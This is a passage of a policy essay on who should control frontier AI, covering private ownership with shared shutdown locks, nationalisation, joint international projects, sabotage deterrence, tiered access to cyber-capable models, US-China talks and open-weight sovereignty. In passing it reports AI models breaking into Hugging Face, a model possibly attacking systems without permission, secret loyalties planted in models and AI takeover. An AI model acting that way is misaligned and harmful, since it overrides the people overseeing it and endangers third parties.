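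Investors would need some reason to believe the government's promise. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and a technical lock that would let other countries shut down the company's computers. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With six countries and a minimum of three messages, no country could stop the company alone, but any four could by withholding their messages. A host government prepared to break a treaty could still try to remove the lock from the data centres on its territory before using force against the company.

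#### The comparison with nationalisation

Bostrom's first argument against nationalisation is that about 95.8% of the world's population lives outside the United States and would have no share in an American government project. He compares such a project with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and everyone else has none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. A project that all Americans own equally would therefore have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal by this measure.

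That result depends on the size of the host country. China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people, so a project owned equally by the citizens of either country would have a coefficient of about 0.83 and easily beat open investment. A joint project of countries with more than a tenth of the world's population would also beat it. The comparison also looks worse for open investment within the United States. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% there own 54% of listed shares, so most Americans would have a larger formal say as voters than as investors.

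He has two replies that don't depend on the host's size. Governments around the world would tax profits and dividends and could spend the money on people who own no shares. If several companies competed, customers would also get some of the gains through lower prices.

Bostrom also argues that two centres of power are safer than one. Under nationalisation, the people who command the state also command the AI, whereas a separate company can refuse the state's orders and be blocked by the state in turn. He doubts that a secret government project would stay under democratic control, and points out that Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb until after Roosevelt's death. The argument for two centres of power is better than the one from inequality, but it weakens as officials move into the company to keep up with its work. If the partnership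 became close enough, the company and the state would form a single centre of power with private shareholders.

### What shareholders would control

Owning much of a company doesn't necessarily bring much control over it, because shares with equal claims on profit can carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could allot the 1,000-vote shares to its founders and other key parties.

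Suppose 90% of the shares carry 1 vote each, 9% carry 10 votes each and 1% carry 1,000 votes each. Every 100 shares then carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the holders of the top 1% have about 85% of them. A foreign government that owned the full 20% of the company, all in the lowest class of shares, would collect a fifth of the profits and have 1.7% of the votes.

Bostrom says his numbers are only an example and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But founders have strong reasons to keep control, and he notes that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are both controlled by a few shareholders even though they are listed companies. US law also lets officials stop foreigners from buying control, cap their ownership or restrict their votes. Officials already use such powers over defence contractors, and would have at least as much reason to use them over a developer of very capable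 AI.

Shareholders also can't guarantee access for their own countries. Bostrom accepts that the host country might forbid sales of the strongest AI to foreigners, and perhaps to its own citizens, and that China would probably continue its own projects for that reason. He answers that foreigners would at least share the profits, which they wouldn't under nationalisation. That may satisfy an investment fund, but it wouldn't have helped a hospital that lost its AI system under the US order of June 2026.

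### Selective access in 2026

The argument for competition depends on developers selling their best models to almost anyone who can pay. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI sold weaker or more restricted versions to the public and gave full capability to customers they chose.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would let eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that wider release of models like it would have to wait for better safeguards. Anthropic chose which organisations got access, and many of them had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

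On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after consulting the US government and others. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had meanwhile spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

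The project did a lot of good for people who never got access. Members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and each one a company fixes makes everyone who uses its software safer. Members also gained a commercial advantage. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A competing consultancy without the model would have struggled to match that, however much it spent.

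OpenAI similarly restricted Astra, which it classed on 1 September as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety reasons for the restriction were that criminals might use the model and that the model might attack something without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Other defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams.

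OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Selected Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already tested the model when it spoke to Axios on 7 August, so it had Astra internally for at least 27 days before the release, although it paused some internal work on safety grounds during that time.

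Two months later OpenAI had a better model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, and also kept it from the public. It went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for teams that simulate attacks. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra didn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. So selected customers now had a more capable model than the public, not just different safeguards.

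The safety reasons were serious. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, and a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The companies also had commercial reasons, since Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. These motives don't conflict, and outsiders can't easily tell which one determines the outcome of a particular application.

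#### How much the conditions of access matter

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of a test of how much a customer's level of access affects what Claude Opus 5.5 can do for them. Anthropic gave the model ten challenges that involved planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each, and repeated the test under the safeguards for different customers.

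| Customer | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Verified teams that simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

All three groups had the same model, so the safeguards account for the whole difference. The test covers the sort of work that Anthropic wants to restrict, and someone using the model to write a legal brief would not notice a gap. But cyber operations are one of the fields that matter most for power, and there an ordinary customer had practically none of the model's capability.

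Anthropic decides who belongs in which group. Its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's line of work, the laws the applicant operates under and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the highest tier, it reviews each new organisation together with the US government. It may later narrow or withdraw access, and it normally requires customers to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

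Much of this would be sensible in any programme that provides access to dangerous capabilities. A rule against helping soldiers with cyberattacks might even prevent an abuse of power. But a customer who depends on the model has to accept the company's monitoring and judgement, and a foreign customer in the highest tier also has to satisfy American officials.

### A customer and an employee on the same day

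On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one can compare a member of the public who bought Fable 5.2 that day with the people who built it.

| | Customer with Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The new model for most work; an older model for blocked requests | The new model, and any unreleased ones |
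| Safeguards | Block exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research | The company can switch them off for tests |
| Volume | Whatever the customer can afford within usage limits | Over 1,000 agents on one engineer's project |
| Timing | From 9 November | Earlier, probably by more than a week |

For most work, Fable 5.2 customers were close behind users of Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 wrote and checked ordinary code just as well, and Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. Blocked cyber requests went to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. A customer who asked for help with an exploit therefore got an answer from an older model, or no help if that model also refused.

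Anthropic's staff did not face this limit. In the company's own test of how well models find known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Many employees may use the safeguarded version for everyday work, but the company can run either model without safeguards whenever it chooses.

Customers with access to the same model can't all afford to use it on the same scale. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that one Anthropic engineer had over 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents write, test and review a new operating system over eight days. If a thousand agents each wrote 20 tokens a second throughout, they would produce about 13.8 billion tokens. At the public price, that output would cost a customer about $550,000, plus the cost of the tokens the agents read. A bank or a government department could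 afford that, but a local newspaper investigating the bank could not.

The operating system project also shows that staff probably had the model more than a week before the public. A thousand agents can do a great deal in a week, even though a week hardly matters for most purposes. Newsbricks reports that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier attempt by an unreleased Claude model took 11 days, so Anthropic's staff had also been using a model that no customer could buy.

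OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes company-wide monitoring of Astra's work and an evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. These measures make it harder for a rogue employee to misuse a model, but they protect much less against the executives who can change them.

### When competition limits power

Competition limits how long a developer can keep a better model to itself, if a competitor is close behind and willing to sell. Suppose one company waits three months before it sells each new model, and a competitor sells models that are two months behind the first company's internal ones. Customers can then buy a better model from the competitor, so the first company loses sales by waiting. If the competitor is nine months behind, the first company could wait almost nine months without losing customers.

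In 2026 the developers' models were close in capability, but the developers were not always willing to sell access to them. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced Astra three months later and, like Anthropic, reserved the most dangerous capabilities for chosen customers. If every company restricts the same capability, customers can't get it by switching. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse off than attackers, who could remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

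A shared restriction may still be right. It concentrates power less if companies publish their criteria, let an independent body hear appeals, and widen access as safeguards improve. To Anthropic's credit, Project Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 and then opened applications to any security team. But outside the company, only a government could have forced this expansion, and the same government could have ordered the company to stop it.

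A customer in France who can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI is well protected against a bad decision by either company, but not against a US government order that covers both. Even if it owned shares in either company, the customer would still need a supplier under another government, and enough control over its own data and software to move before the old service stopped.

Competition limits political power most when the public can buy the capabilities that matter in a struggle for it. Many people benefit when anyone can rent an excellent AI programmer or lawyer. But if companies keep cyber operations, military planning or automated AI research in-house, or sell them only to customers that they and their governments approve, the same few people can keep the decisive advantage even in a market that looks fiercely competitive.

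## The case for a single project under public control

If a few people are likely to control the strongest AI anyway, it may be better for them to answer to voters than to shareholders. That is the main appeal of a single project, in which only one organisation, national or international, trains the most capable models. Companies could still sell services based on those models, but one or more governments would decide what the models do and who may use them.

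### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known early statement of the national version in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He called this mainly a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option. As of November 2026, the leading American developers are still separate companies, but his deadline has not passed.

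Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. He thought a chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the US government, and he compared private control to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argued that the American military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries prevent it. He added that the structures AI companies set up to govern themselves had collapsed at their first test. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

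His list of safeguards includes generals refusing illegal orders. An army of obedient AI systems would remove that safeguard, so centuries of democratic control over human soldiers are weaker evidence that democracies could control automated ones.

A public project that copied the American nuclear chain of command would put one person in charge, because the president can order a nuclear launch alone, as *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks points out. Members of Congress have proposed laws to change that. Yet *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) calls for something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked.

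The security argument is more practical. Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former government hackers. They concluded that the Chinese government had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, which would mean that the United States had no real lead over China. Their public evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It includes a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a hacking campaign aimed at OpenAI's staff, but much of the rest comes from anonymous insiders. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that no company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage unless a government vetted its staff and guarded its data centres.

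A merger would not fix every problem that Harris and Harris found. American data centres rely on components from Chinese manufacturers, and a government data centre would too until the United States could make its own, which would take years. Harris and Harris also write that a large fraction of researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals, whom they consider a security risk. A project that turned those researchers away would lose much of its talent.

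Merging the companies would also end the race between them. Aschenbrenner imagined having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests were ambiguous. One organisation can make that decision by itself, whereas a company that waits may lose to one that doesn't. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to wait, all five would wait only 33% of the time. Needing many people to agree therefore makes a pause harder, just as it makes a coup harder.

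The idea appeals to people with very different politics. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. According to War on the Rocks, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. An executive order that November set up a federal programme called the Genesis Mission and made the same comparison, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). But the order left the developers in private hands.

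On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a weapon of mass destruction can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. Three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) made clear that he wanted to expropriate the owners, not rescue them. Ackerman objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the security state closely involved. Both would take command away from executives, but they might well disagree about who should have it.

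#### Whether governments will take over anyway

A US president might be able to create a single project without formally nationalising any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch make companies accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president who used those powers to claim most of the country's AI chips would leave other developers unable to train a competing model, even though their ownership had not changed. Courts might reject such a broad use of the Act.

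Aschenbrenner thought the government was certain to step in once officials understood what the companies were building. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that armed forces also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and that governments have remained customers of those industries. Nationalising a large industry is expensive, and a state can usually keep its secrets and its technological lead without doing so.

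Forethought adds that high costs don't have to leave only one developer. If a model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies could each train one, take half the revenue and still make a profit. Governments can also get heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships. Aschenbrenner would count those as forms of his project, so much of the disagreement is about whether the companies would merge.

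Adam Thierer opposes government control of any kind. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of goals such as safety and sharing wealth. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't answer Aschenbrenner. He also normally opposes heavy government involvement in industry, but thinks superintelligence is an exception because of its military power.

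### Sabotage by rivals

A country that openly tries to dominate the world with AI gives its rivals a reason to stop it first. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. According to Common Dreams' summary of the paper, they expect any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. Each side refrains from seeking dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

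A simple model shows when the threat would be credible. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project achieves dominance without interference, and *L* the loss the rival would then suffer. Sabotage cuts that chance by a fraction *s* but causes the rival a loss of *C*, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking if *q* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, if the chance of dominance is 30%, sabotage halves it, *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, attacking spares the rival an expected loss of 15 and causes a loss of 10, so the rival attacks.

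A single project probably makes *q* larger, because it gathers a country's best researchers and chips under one command with the aim of winning. It may also make *s* larger, because the rival has only one target to hit. Better defences reduce *s*, and reassurance can also help prevent an attack. If the rival believed a promise that would halve its loss to 50, the attack would be worth only 7.5, less than it costs.

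Secrecy makes such a promise hard to believe. A rival that can't see inside a project has to guess how close it is to success and may assume the worst. Yet the case for a national project rests partly on keeping rivals out. The same problem could arise without a merger, since a rival that feared the leading American company would also have a reason to attack that company's data centres. But a company with products to sell can more plausibly claim that it isn't trying to disarm anyone.

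Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think China might wait until an American developer is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, and then covertly disrupt the developer's remaining work. They propose securing an American project from the start and combining it with operations to disrupt similar projects elsewhere. If both countries followed this advice, each would have reason to expect attacks on its data centres from the day it started building them.

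*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing a race as unavoidable helps to bring it about. Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, which gives the objection some support. Chinese officials can also read what American advisers publish. Still, the United States and China were competing over chips before the essay appeared, so it can't have created the rivalry.

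### A joint international project

A country could reduce the threat of sabotage by sharing its project. Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to build superintelligence together, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. In Aschenbrenner's coalition, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, would give up their own projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

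Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the membership of the first project could matter a lot. It assumes that developers can make AI follow instructions reliably. Somebody must then choose the instructions, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board.

Suppose AI can also take over AI research and improve itself so quickly (an "intelligence explosion") that the project is soon far ahead of everyone else. The board might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a competing system. The project would in effect be a world government, and although the board could choose to hand power back, nobody could make it do so.

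Forethought describes this as unfinished work and calls its examples speculative. The scenario requires very rapid, long-lasting progress that depends little on outside suppliers. A project led by a company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over. Other states could check a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got a copy of the weights.

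A consortium of governments would be harder to check from outside, since it could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies. Forethought still prefers a consortium, because if one member became more authoritarian the others could oppose it. That protection works only if the other members have some real control over the project. If one country hosts all the data centres and employs all the engineers, its partners may have little control even if they have votes.

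#### Members and votes

Forethought would restrict membership to democracies, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project.

Its other argument is about how many people a project would represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people is an increase of about one. This is a reasonable way to count if the goal is a diversity of moral views, which may grow slowly once many people are included. But it gives very little weight to the billions of people left out, for whom having a vote matters a lot.

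Forethought suggests that each country in the coalition should have a fixed share of the votes. If every person had a vote, a country could take over the project by growing its population very quickly, which AI could make possible, for instance if digital minds counted as citizens. Giving every country one vote would leave about 100 small countries each with at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

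The table compares the three rules for an imaginary coalition. Country A has 300 million people, B has 60 million and C has 5 million. C then adds digital citizens until it has a billion.

| Share of votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One vote per person, at first | 82% | 16% | 1% |
| One vote per person, after C grows | 22% | 4% | 74% |
| Fixed weights agreed at the start | 50% | 35% | 15% |

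If decisions need more than half of the votes, the fixed weights let A block any decision, but A needs at least one partner to pass one. Forethought acknowledges that the weights would also look less fair as real populations changed.

Partly for that reason, Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964 did this. They could expect each other to return to negotiate because none of them had become all-powerful in the meantime. But the winners of an intelligence explosion might prefer to keep the temporary rules. A shared lock on the data centres, like the one Bostrom proposes for a privately owned project, would give the other members some way to hold the winners to the agreement.

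Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Both would reduce *L* in the model of sabotage above. Forethought's proposal would still give authoritarian states little formal power, so China would have to trust assurances from the countries it fears most.

All these proposals depend on taking the world government scenario seriously. Forethought says only that the scenario makes them more desirable, and leaves open whether a joint project would be a good idea overall.

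### One Western project or several

In a 2024 Forethought paper, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western AGI project with having several, looking at racing, security against theft and the concentration of power. By "Western" they meant mostly American. Racing matters mainly because developers in a hurry spend less on safety and find it harder to slow down in the crucial period between human-level AI and superintelligence.

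#### Racing and safety

A single project would reduce racing within the West, though teams inside it could still compete. Regulation could also restrain racing between separate companies. Competition encourages some safety work, because companies publish research to look responsible and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A monopoly would have less reason to do either.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A country that is far ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead, so a merger that speeds up American development might eventually make a pause easier. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30 months away. Pooling American chips cuts the American time to 18 months. If China speeds up only a little, to 27 months, the American lead grows from 6 months to 9. If China also merges its projects and needs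 only 22 months, the lead shrinks to 4.

Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project, and China might try to delay it by blockading Taiwan. Even with a large lead, the project might not pause for more safety tests. If the government created it to beat China, officials would find it politically hard to stop.

#### Security against theft

One project has fewer security systems to defend than several, and the government would probably help defend them. If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of three developers, and the attempts are independent, they have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. A single project could be twice as likely to lose its weights as any one of those developers and still be safer than the three together.

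But the government could also protect separate companies, or require them to protect themselves. If that cut the chance of theft to 3% for each of three companies, the chance that at least one lost its weights would be about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% for a single project. A merged project would also attract earlier and more determined attacks and, if large enough, could have more staff and buildings to defend than the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from. They add that China would have both the strongest motive and some of the best thieves, so the extra security would probably do more to stop smaller groups than to stop China.

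#### Power

They are more confident that a single project would be worse for the concentration of power. It would have more resources than any one company would have if there were several, and no Western competitor could expose a secret loyalty. The government would also work more closely with one project than with many, because there is only one president and officials have limited time. Developers and the state would therefore be less able to check each other.

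Lawmakers could limit the damage by forbidding the project to lobby, advertise or invest in media companies, and by requiring it to publish its risk assessments. But Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

#### Their conclusion and its critics

Their best guess was that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They were more confident that the question was uncertain, and thought that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also expected that how well a project was designed would matter much more than whether there was one project or several.

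They listed several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be secure enough, or governments will fail to regulate several projects. China might also have too few chips to respond to a merger of American projects, in which case the American lead would grow. The last possibility deserves some weight because China has a small share of the world's AI compute.

Critics reply that the comparison gives too little weight to the risk that people lose control of AI itself. Who commands a very capable system matters only if the system obeys someone. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they said was lower than many others' estimates. They had not modelled how the two risks trade off.

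Whether a merger is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover would be without it. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad, and a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but raises the risk of a human dictatorship by 2 percentage points. If the takeover risk was 8%, the merger removes 0.8 points and does more harm than good. If the risk was 50%, it removes 5 points and is clearly worthwhile.

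The critics also disagree about bureaucracy. Hadshar and Davidson counted it as a drawback because it might reduce the American lead, but someone who fears losing control of AI may welcome anything that gives safety researchers more time. However, a slow organisation may also do its safety work badly, and it gains no time if it is racing another country. The physicist Max Tegmark called a race to AGI a "suicide race" when the US-China commission recommended its Manhattan Project.

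Fear of losing control of AI doesn't necessarily favour a public project, because it can also lead to calls for a pause, which a government running its own project would have to impose on itself. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the whole industry to depart from its default path. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

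### One project to train, many companies to sell

Hadshar and Davidson suggested a compromise that divides AI development between a single project and many private companies. The project would do the initial training, which uses enormous amounts of data and compute to give a model its general abilities, and would test the result for catastrophic risks. It would then have to give the companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models for particular uses, build products and compete to sell them.

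The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public, because it would have no products to sell. Western companies would not race to train ever larger models, because only the project could train them. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and the companies could look for hidden flaws in what the project gave them.

If each company gets the model's weights, it can examine them closely, but thieves have many more places to steal them from. If the weights stay on the project's servers, they are easier to guard, but the companies can see only what the project lets them see, so a secret loyalty put in during the initial training would be harder to find.

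The project would also keep its own AI researchers to improve the next model, so it could still pull ahead of everyone else. If it stopped sharing, the companies would have nothing to sell. They might campaign against such a decision, which is some protection, but they could not quickly replace the project. The compromise would prevent many ordinary abuses of a monopoly, but it would work less well against a government determined to take control.

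The same ideas could work without a merger. Companies could keep training their own models but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable one. Regulators could also make the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold each year, competitors would never be more than about a year behind. Several organisations could then still train a frontier model, though this would also spread the weights more widely.

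### How far governments have moved towards joint control

No group of governments has set up a joint project to build AGI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, says scholars have proposed many international bodies for AI, including some modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European physics laboratory CERN. When UN members discussed the matter at a 2024 summit, they had neither the will nor the money to create an ambitious institution. Chesterman thinks major changes to global institutions usually need a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War and the atomic energy agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

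The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have at least begun to talk. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) proposes that they start by exchanging information about risks and work towards common tests. Under this proposal, a neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and auditors would certify models from both countries, including open-weight ones, before release. This would be much less than a joint project, but it would give the two countries a shared say in which models are released.

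By 21 September, Chinese and US officials had discussed AI during their trade negotiations, in exchanges that China Daily described as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that week, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

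In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each country would also have a channel for quickly warning the other about a serious incident. This could be useful if rivals do threaten sabotage, because a government whose data centre failed could use it to ask whether the cause was an attack or an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, before the talks, that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

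Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

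Human involvement is worth agreeing on because it might prevent a war started by a software error, but it does little to limit the concentration of power. The rule as Bessent described it doesn't specify how many people must be involved or whom they must answer to, so a president who personally commanded an army of obedient machines would satisfy it.

The United States has accepted talks, a warning channel and a verbal promise about military decisions, but no limits on its lead. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

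China has accepted the dialogue and endorsed human control in general terms, while continuing to develop its own chips and models. Neither government agreed in any of the announcements to let the other inspect its data centres, to limit what its own developers may train, or to share authority over a single model.

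## The case for spreading capability across many countries

A country that has no say over the foreign companies whose models it uses can try to avoid being cut off. It can run open-weight models, or it can build sovereign AI, meaning its own ability to train, run or govern AI systems without another state's permission. Supporters of both think that no company or foreign government should be able to withhold a technology that hospitals, banks and armies depend on. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral and has a commercial interest in this view, wrote a few days after the June cut-off that his company exists to give everyone the best AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations", according to Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I* (2026).

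### The open-weight argument

A developer that sells API access can close an account, change the model or raise the price, but it has no such power over a copy on the customer's own computers. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, says one attraction of open models after June 2026 is that no country can suddenly ban them. A government can still forbid their use on its own territory, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, but copies in other countries would keep working.

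Konwinski compares AI with the early internet. The telecommunications and computing companies of the time had strong incentives to build a closed system, but Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build on the network without asking permission. Konwinski thinks open AI research would also be safer, since more people could find mistakes. But he does not support openness regardless of the consequences. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions enough compute to work on frontier models. The comparison is weaker for training, because anyone with a computer could use the internet's protocols once they were public, whereas a new frontier model, as Konwinski notes, costs billions of dollars.

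Downloads suggest that open release has spread influence among developers. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads from Hugging Face before late 2022. Developers outside the top 20 have since increased their share from about 20% to more than half, even when each adapted model counts towards the original developer's share. But a download of a small image generator counts as much as a download of Kimi K3, so these figures measure popularity better than power. Two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, had about 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, which Longpre and colleagues think could be the start of a new consolidation.

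A developer that releases one model's weights can still keep its next model private. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, who for this reason warns against counting on companies to keep releasing weights and thinks Europe needs several developers of its own.

### What a country can own, and what it costs

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), Kevin Frazier calls a country's sovereignty strong if it controls all of its data, compute, talent and energy for AI, and weak if it shares some of that control with trusted allies. No country has strong sovereignty by this definition, since even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Woodward and Rogoyski instead ask which capabilities a country controls and how much each costs. The costs below are their rough estimates.

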